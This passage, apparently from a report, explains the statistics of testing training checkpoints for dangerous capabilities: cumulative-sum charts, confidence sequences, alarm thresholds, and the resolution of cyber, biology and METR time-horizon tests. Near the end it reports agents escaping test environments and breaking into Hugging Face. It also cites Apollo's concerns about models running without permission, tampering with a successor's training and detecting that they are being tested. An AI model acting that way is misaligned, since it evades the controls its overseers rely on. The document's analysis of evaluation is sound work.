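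The table below gives the same chapter's figures for the average number of checkpoints until an alarm. The second column converts the rise into points on a 100-question test with a standard error of 4 points. Both rules test for falls as well as rises.

| Lasting rise | On the 100-question test | Single score beyond 3 standard errors | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 370 | 465 |
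| 0.5 standard errors | 2 points | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 4 points | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The chart detects small rises much faster than the other rule, and very large ones slightly more slowly. For a 10-point jump, both rules take about three checkpoints. According to the chapter, practitioners often run both rules together.

A developer who only needs to detect rises can ignore falls, which doubles the average time to a false alarm to about 930 checkpoints. The chance of a false alarm in a run of 20 checkpoints is then about 2%. Lowering h to 4 raises that chance to about 5% and shortens the average delay in detecting a 4-point rise from 10.4 checkpoints to 8.4, which is still long for a run of 20. Detecting small rises quickly requires more questions per checkpoint.

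*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict patients' risks, tested the same trade-off on more realistic data. It ran 48 simulations with a shift added partway through. Doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while detected shifts fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay among detected shifts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods.

The limit h can also be set from a mathematical guarantee. If each step adds the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability after the change and its probability before, setting h = log γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ steps. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states this guarantee and Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, for large h, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case delay. With k = 0.5, the chart above is already in this form, so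 h = 5 guarantees an average of at least e⁵, or about 148, checkpoints before a false alarm. The true average is about 930, so a developer who relies on the guarantee alone will set h higher than needed and wait longer for an alarm.

After dismissing an alarm as false, the developer has to restart the chart. Starting C at h/2 instead of zero makes the chart more sensitive in case the alarm was real. In the textbook's example, this head start reduces the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.35, but reduces the average time to a false alarm only from 465 to 430.

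### Scores that rise during normal training

Factory charts assume that the process stays level until something goes wrong, but a model in training is supposed to improve. Suppose the pass rate rises steadily from 20% by 1 point per checkpoint, and the developer keeps comparing each score with 20%. Even without noise, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 will raise an alarm at the eighth checkpoint of every such run, though nothing has gone wrong.

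The expected score in step 2 therefore has to follow the expected trend, so that C adds up only departures from it. The developer can estimate the trend from earlier training runs or extrapolate it from earlier checkpoints in the same run. The estimate should exclude the checkpoints being tested, because a real jump in their scores would otherwise raise the expected score they are compared with.

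An error in the predicted trend also accumulates. If scores rise half a point more per checkpoint than the developer predicted, the same chart will raise an alarm by the thirteenth checkpoint, again even if the scores have no noise. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the developer's purpose, since faster progress than expected may be worth investigating.

Reusing one test creates a similar problem if the expected scores come from a different test. Suppose all checkpoints attempt the same 100 questions, which happen to be 2.8 points easier than the questions used to set the trend, a typical amount of question noise. Answer noise is also about 2.8 points, so the easier questions add about one standard error to every checkpoint's score, and the chart raises a false alarm after about ten checkpoints. Setting the trend with scores on the same questions avoids this.

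In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tried such charts on real training runs, though with small image models and for declines instead of rises. The models learned to represent known features of computer-generated images, and many then abruptly lost part of what they had learned. Kakati tested whether three standard methods, including CUSUM, could detect these losses from signals that developers can track without labelled data. The best combinations detected 9 of 26 losses within ten epochs (an epoch is one unit of training).

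The main problem was the signals, most of which kept improving while the models got worse. One signal responded to the loss, and with it CUSUM caught 23 to 25 of the 26, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs that had no loss. But calculating that signal required knowing how the images were generated, which a developer wouldn't normally know. An alarm rule would fail in the same way if the capability score didn't respond to a new skill.

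Kakati also compared two ways of setting expectations. One used the early part of each run, but 7 of the 26 losses began during that calibration period. The other subtracted the typical change in four separate control runs. For one signal, subtracting the control change produced far fewer false alarms and about as many timely detections, but for another it led to alarms in most runs of one group that had no losses. Four control runs is a small sample, and a developer of large models may have no more than that.

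A chart of departures from a trend can fail to signal that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because C stays near zero if capability rises exactly as predicted. The developer needs a second rule that compares the pass rate itself with the threshold.

### Looking at results as they arrive

Checking a single checkpoint's results repeatedly also makes errors more likely. Agentic tasks can take hours, and a developer may check the score as results come in and stop once it looks decisive. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size chosen in advance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models and examined the results 200 times as answers accumulated. Several standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another in 30% to 51% of runs. The paper proposes a method that keeps the chance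 of any such error across all looks at or below a level chosen in advance.

That method is one of a family based on confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with at least a 95% probability that every interval contains the true value. The developer can check the results after every question and stop for any reason without weakening this guarantee.

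A betting example shows how this is possible. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that a checkpoint's true pass rate is 20% or less. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.875. At a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the gambler expects no profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1 in 20. If the developer raises an alarm only when the money reaches 20 dollars, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however many times it checks the results.

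The gambler needs 31 passes in 100 questions to reach 20 dollars, while a test planned for exactly 100 questions needs only 28. The stricter threshold lets the developer stop early if the evidence is strong or continue if it is unclear. If the true pass rate is 30%, the gambler reaches 20 dollars after about 110 questions on average. Testing 20 checkpoints this way still requires a Bonferroni correction, which raises the target to 400 dollars and the average number of questions to about 220.

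Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for the width of one such sequence. For pass-or-fail results it becomes

**score ± 0.85 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α))/t)**

where t is the number of questions so far, α is the permitted error rate and the logarithms are natural. After 100 questions with α = 0.05, the interval extends 20 points on each side of the score, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary interval at a score of 20%. This simple formula allows for the noise at a pass rate of 50%, which is higher than at 20%. Howard and colleagues recommend more precise versions that need a computer, one of which stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval from small samples to very large ones. Even so, an interval twice as wide needs about four times as many questions to become equally narrow.

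Predictions can recover some of this loss. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will pass, then uses those predictions to choose which questions to ask. The confidence sequence remains valid even if the predictions are poor.

Confidence sequences don't replace the cumulative-sum chart. They remain valid if the true pass rate changes as results arrive, but they then cover the average rate so far. If ten checkpoints have a true pass rate of 20% and the eleventh has 30%, that average is only 20.9%. To estimate the latest checkpoint's pass rate, a developer has to start a new sequence for it.

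### Showing that a capability is absent

Failing to detect a capability doesn't show that it is absent. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 100 questions and the later one scores 2 points higher, with a standard error of 4 points. The rise isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from −6 to 10 points, so a true rise of 9 points would fit the data.

To show that a checkpoint is below the threshold, the developer has to start by assuming that it has reached the threshold, and the test has to produce evidence against that assumption. Suppose the threshold is 30%, the test has 100 independent questions and the standard is one-sided 95% confidence. The developer can then conclude that the checkpoint's pass rate is below 30% only if it passes at most 22 questions. A checkpoint with a rate of exactly 30% would score that low 4.8% of the time. With 39 or more passes, the developer can conclude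 at the same confidence that the rate is above 30%. A score from 23 to 38 supports neither conclusion.

A checkpoint with a true rate of 20%, well below the threshold, meets the standard for absence only about 74% of the time. One with a true rate of 25% meets it about 29% of the time. Raising the chance to 90% takes around 160 questions for the first checkpoint and nearly 700 for the second.

Equivalence tests apply the same reasoning to changes. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 10 points, and must reject both a rise and a fall of at least that size. With a standard error of 4 points, this requires a measured change of less than 3.4 points in either direction. Even if the model's true score has not changed, a 100-question test will meet that requirement only about 60% of the time.

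*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines equivalence tests with the gambler's method. Its procedure classifies an update as better, worse or negligibly different, and limits the chance of a wrong classification no matter when the developer stops testing. It is for answers that people must grade, and a second language model predicts the grades to reduce their work. Neyman allocation, which concentrates human grading where the second model is unsure, needed more human grades as that model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. It seldom checked the confident predictions, and a single large mistake among those could overturn the result.

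Both kinds of evidence for absence can still mislead if a poor prompt or a missing tool lowered the score. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, accordingly treat the most dangerous ability that any test has found as a lower bound on what a model can do. In their model, if tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of having detected a crossing is

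**1 − e^(−r × d)**

where d is how far the AI system has moved past the threshold and r is the tests' sensitivity. At the moment of crossing, the chance is zero. It reaches 95% only when d is about 3/r. The model leaves out false alarms, and r is hard to estimate for real tests, but it gives a clear reason to act before a test shows that a model has reached the threshold.

### Where to set the alarm

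If the alarm level equals the capability threshold, a checkpoint exactly at the threshold will score too low to trigger it about half the time. With a threshold of 30% and an alarm at 30 passes out of 100, the chance of a miss is 46%. A lower alarm level catches more crossings but produces more false alarms.

The best level depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Suppose a checkpoint's true rate is either 20%, which is safe, or 30%, and let q be the probability of 30% before the test. An alarm has the lower expected cost when

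**(chance of this score at 30%)/(chance of this score at 20%) > ((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)**

For s passes out of 100, the left side is 1.5^s × 0.875^(100 − s), which equals the gambler's money. The table gives the best alarm level when q is 5%. The fourth column assumes that all 20 checkpoints stay at 20% and get fresh questions.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Passes needed for an alarm | False alarms per checkpoint at 20% | At least one false alarm in 20 checkpoints | Misses at 30% |
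|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.6% | 11% | 55% |
| 10 | 26 | 9% | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 22 | 35% | over 99% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 73% | over 99% | 0.2% |

Each tenfold increase in the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm lowers the alarm level by about four passes. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the alarm goes off for most safe checkpoints, so the test hardly affects the decision and the developer needs a longer test. A low alarm level is easier to justify if an alarm leads only to a second, more precise test.

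These costs are usually guesses, and people within a company may disagree about them. Instead of weighing costs, a developer can design a cumulative-sum chart by choosing acceptable average times until an alarm or acceptable error probabilities, according to SAS, a maker of statistical software. Both methods still imply a judgement about costs. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss has chosen the alarm level that would be best for some ratio of costs, even if nobody has worked out that ratio.

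The alarm level also has to allow for progress while the developer responds. Suppose the pass rate could rise by 3 percentage points before the developer can test again and act. To keep the rate from crossing 30%, the alarm then has to catch a checkpoint at 27%. For a 90% chance of catching it with 100 questions, the alarm level has to be 21 passes, and 44% of tests on checkpoints at 20% will trigger a false alarm. With 500 questions, the level can be 122 passes, or 24.4%, and the false-alarm rate falls below 1%.

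## How much can current dangerous-capability tests resolve?

Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer than the 500 questions in the last example. Anthropic runs only 35 of the challenges in Cybench, a hacking test, because of infrastructure limits. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic reports results on 41 flaws, with three attempts at each. Some results come from a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates attacks on whole systems. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved one of these simulations, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

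The table applies the earlier formulas to these three tests, assuming a pass rate near 50%, the default split between question and answer noise, and 80% power. A gain is "spread evenly" if every task's chance of success rises by the same amount, so ω² is zero. It comes from "newly solved tasks" if the model now always passes some tasks it used to always fail, so ω² is δ(1 − δ).

| Test | Tasks × attempts | Detectable change, spread evenly | Detectable change, newly solved tasks | Detectable distance from a threshold |
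|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 × 3 | 13 points | 22 points | 18 points |
| Cybench, Anthropic's version | 35 × 10 | 7 points | 21 points | 18 points |
| Cooling Tower | 1 × 10 | 63 points | – | 44 points |

The Cooling Tower figures apply to that simulation alone, and they are rough because the bell curve fits ten attempts badly.

Tests this small can still detect a new skill. On ExploitBench, only models since Claude Opus 4.6 have made any progress on the attack steps that take place inside the sandbox of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. If one model fails all 41 tasks at some level and the next solves six of them, the coin-toss calculation gives a 3% chance of a split this uneven.

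Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills like exploit development, but only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. A modest lead on 41 tasks could easily be due to chance, and neighbouring checkpoints in one run will usually differ by less than successive models do. Agreement between tests helps a little. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, and names four of them. If two models were equally good and the tests were independent, a model chosen in advance would lead on all four about one time in 16.

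The uncertainty in a Cybench gain depends on how the gain is spread across challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 89% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 96%, with 30 attempts at each challenge. If the improvement is spread evenly, the 7-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points and is certainly real. But if it comes from two or three newly solved challenges, the standard error is 4.4 points, and there might be no gap on a different set of 35 challenges.

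Mythos Preview passed every attempt, so no later model can score higher and the test can't detect further progress. Even a perfect score on 35 challenges shows only, at 95% confidence, that the pass rate on similar challenges is at least 92%.

The ExploitBench leaderboard gives the highest level a model reaches in three attempts. A model that reaches a level in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of reaching it at least once in three, so results for two checkpoints are comparable only if both had the same number of attempts. The leaderboard also gives the average number of capabilities shown, out of 16. This average gives partial credit and is probably a better measure of small changes.

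Three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower show that the model can complete it, but the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 11% to 60%. Suppose an earlier checkpoint had failed all ten of its attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, all three successes would come from the same checkpoint 21% of the time by chance.

Short attempts can also hide a skill. AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 attack steps, and the newest models make much of their progress after using more than a million tokens. A developer who limits each attempt to a million tokens to test more checkpoints would miss that progress.

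### Biology tests that need people

Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern what a person could do with a model's help, so the most direct tests need human participants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes threat simulations in which novices carry out the core steps of a safe stand-in for an attack, with or without access to a model. It says these studies need enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects.

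Measuring how much a model helps novices takes a lot of participants. If 20% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, a study needs about 290 people in each group for 80% power. If the model doubles the success rate to 40%, about 80 people in each group are enough. Repeating either study at every checkpoint would be impractical, so developers need cheaper tests of related skills and expert judgement about what the scores mean.

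Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 shows how uncertain that judgement can be. The company treats the model as able to help make existing types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1). It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The sample-size formula can't give the number of questions needed to resolve this uncertainty until someone decides which test score corresponds to CB-2.

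### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a widely used measure of software and AI research skills. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, experts estimate the time instead.
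2. Run the model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs.
3. Check the runs for cheating, and correct the scores.
4. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

**P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)**

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

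METR's time-horizon estimates have very wide intervals. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

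The rise from 4.8 to 12 hours between the two models is 1.3 doublings. If we treat the intervals as symmetric in doublings, which is only roughly true, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If the errors are also independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 doublings and a z-score of 1.0. The minimum detectable change would be 3.6 doublings, or a twelvefold increase in the horizon.

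This overstates the problem, because both models attempted largely the same tasks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the z-score would be 2.3 and the minimum detectable change 1.6 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a rate of one doubling every four months for the original plot. At that rate, 1.6 doublings is still more than six months of progress, and neighbouring checkpoints are usually much closer together than that.

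### Why a shortage of long tasks widens the interval

Tasks near a model's horizon provide the most information about where its success rate crosses 50%. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, a 10-point error in the pass rate near that crossing doubles or halves the estimated horizon.

The size of that error depends mostly on the number of tasks. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each have a 50% pass rate, the choice of tasks accounts for 92% of the variance after six runs per task, so unlimited further runs would reduce the standard error by only 4%.

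With 40 such tasks near the crossing, the standard error of the pass rate is 6.7 points, and the 95% interval for the horizon extends by a factor of 2.5 in each direction. With 10 tasks, the factor is 6.2. These figures assume the steepness of the curve is known, so the real interval would be somewhat wider.

A shortage of long tasks mainly raises the upper end of the confidence interval. METR computes the interval with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to many resampled sets of tasks. If a model fails only three very long tasks, about 5% of these sets will contain none of the three. The model never fails a long task in those sets, so the estimated horizon can be extremely high. A 95% interval excludes only the top 2.5% of estimates, so some of these extreme estimates remain inside it.

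METR's test was running short of hard tasks by early 2026. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Cotra, who works at METR, called the test nearly saturated and added that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview had reported a striking leap in its scores on many tests, so a precise estimate would have been especially useful for this model.

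Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for these errors widens the intervals by 14%, about as much as losing a quarter of the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

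The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If a checkpoint's horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability or a small error in its score can change that horizon substantially.

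In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

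Longer tasks should narrow the intervals, but open-ended tasks add new sources of noise. Researchers have to read each evaluation design, which takes much longer than checking bug fixes automatically, and two researchers may disagree. A four-level scale, with grades such as "borderline above the bar", is also a coarse measure of progress between checkpoints. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

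### How often safety frameworks call for testing

Early safety frameworks tied the timing of tests to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

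These intervals affect how precise the tests need to be. If the pass rate follows the law fitted by Krajewski and colleagues, and its negative logarithm halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a pass rate of 20% would rise to 27% after a doubling of compute, 35% after a fourfold increase and 39% after a sixfold increase. A paired test with 100 questions has a minimum detectable change of 11 points, so it could reliably detect the last two rises but not the first. Detecting the first would take about 250 questions. A developer who tests more often needs either a larger test or a rule that accumulates evidence over several checkpoints.

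Events can also trigger testing. AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training, and again after major updates, new tools or outside advances that could unlock more capability. General benchmarks often have thousands of questions, so they can detect small overall changes. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that models with similar general scores may differ in narrow areas that matter for risk. A trigger based on general scores would miss a gain confined to one of those areas.

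A developer can't choose a δ for the sample-size formula if its safety framework doesn't set a measurable threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

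Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, so low scores don't prove that the companies test badly. But vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promises. A commitment to detect a 5-point rise with 80% power would be much easier to check than one to test as appropriate. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

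### Is testing the final checkpoint too late?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access well before the final checkpoint. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives three main reasons. A model can cause serious harm inside the company before release, for example by running without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test less informative.

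Apollo's main example involves Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks and once broke into Hugging Face. Apollo points out that final-checkpoint testing couldn't have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

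The danger from internal use is a strong reason to measure a model's capabilities before that use begins. It doesn't require testing every checkpoint, since most are only saved copies that nobody uses. Apollo's point about procedures supports giving evaluators more access, and more precise capability scores wouldn't address it. Frequent testing also carries risk. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped during evaluations in which OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards, so every extra test of a dangerous skill is another chance for something to go wrong.

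Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. In November, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, not how capable each checkpoint is. But such access could also make capability scores more trustworthy. Apollo suggests that outsiders could examine sensitive information and publish only their conclusions. Evaluators who had seen every checkpoint's scores could check whether a developer had reported only the most convenient ones.

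Testing during a training run is also slow. METR's full procedure usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the evaluation runs should need only about a day. The rest of the time goes to setting up the model, repairing broken tasks and checking for cheating. At that speed, testing 20 checkpoints one after another would take at least 20 weeks. A developer could reuse much of the setup, but reviewers would still have to check new runs. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that evaluators may learn little from a benchmark when an early-stage model has not yet been fine-tuned, so the result may be too low.

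A developer can avoid some of this work by leaving a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A company can also act without a precise score. OpenAI, for example, paused some work on its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

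But if a developer takes precautions unless a test rules out danger, the size of the test still affects how often those precautions are unnecessary. Suppose the threshold is a 30% pass rate and a checkpoint's true rate is 20%. With 41 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the developer could rule out the threshold at 95% confidence only if the checkpoint passed seven tasks or fewer, which would happen 41% of the time. The other 59% of the time, the developer would take precautions that the checkpoint didn't need. With 100 questions, that would happen about 26% of the time.

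Expert judgement can draw on evidence that test scores don't contain, but it is also uncertain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain.

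Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed people can differ this much after a long investigation, a quick expert judgement on each checkpoint is unlikely to be precise.

A developer can partly substitute a wider safety margin for a better test, or the reverse. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate and the developer wants a 90% chance of raising an alarm for a checkpoint exactly at that level. With 41 tasks and three attempts at each, the alarm must be set about 8 percentage points below the threshold. With 400 tasks, 2.6 points are enough, so the developer can let training continue closer to the threshold without a greater risk of missing it.
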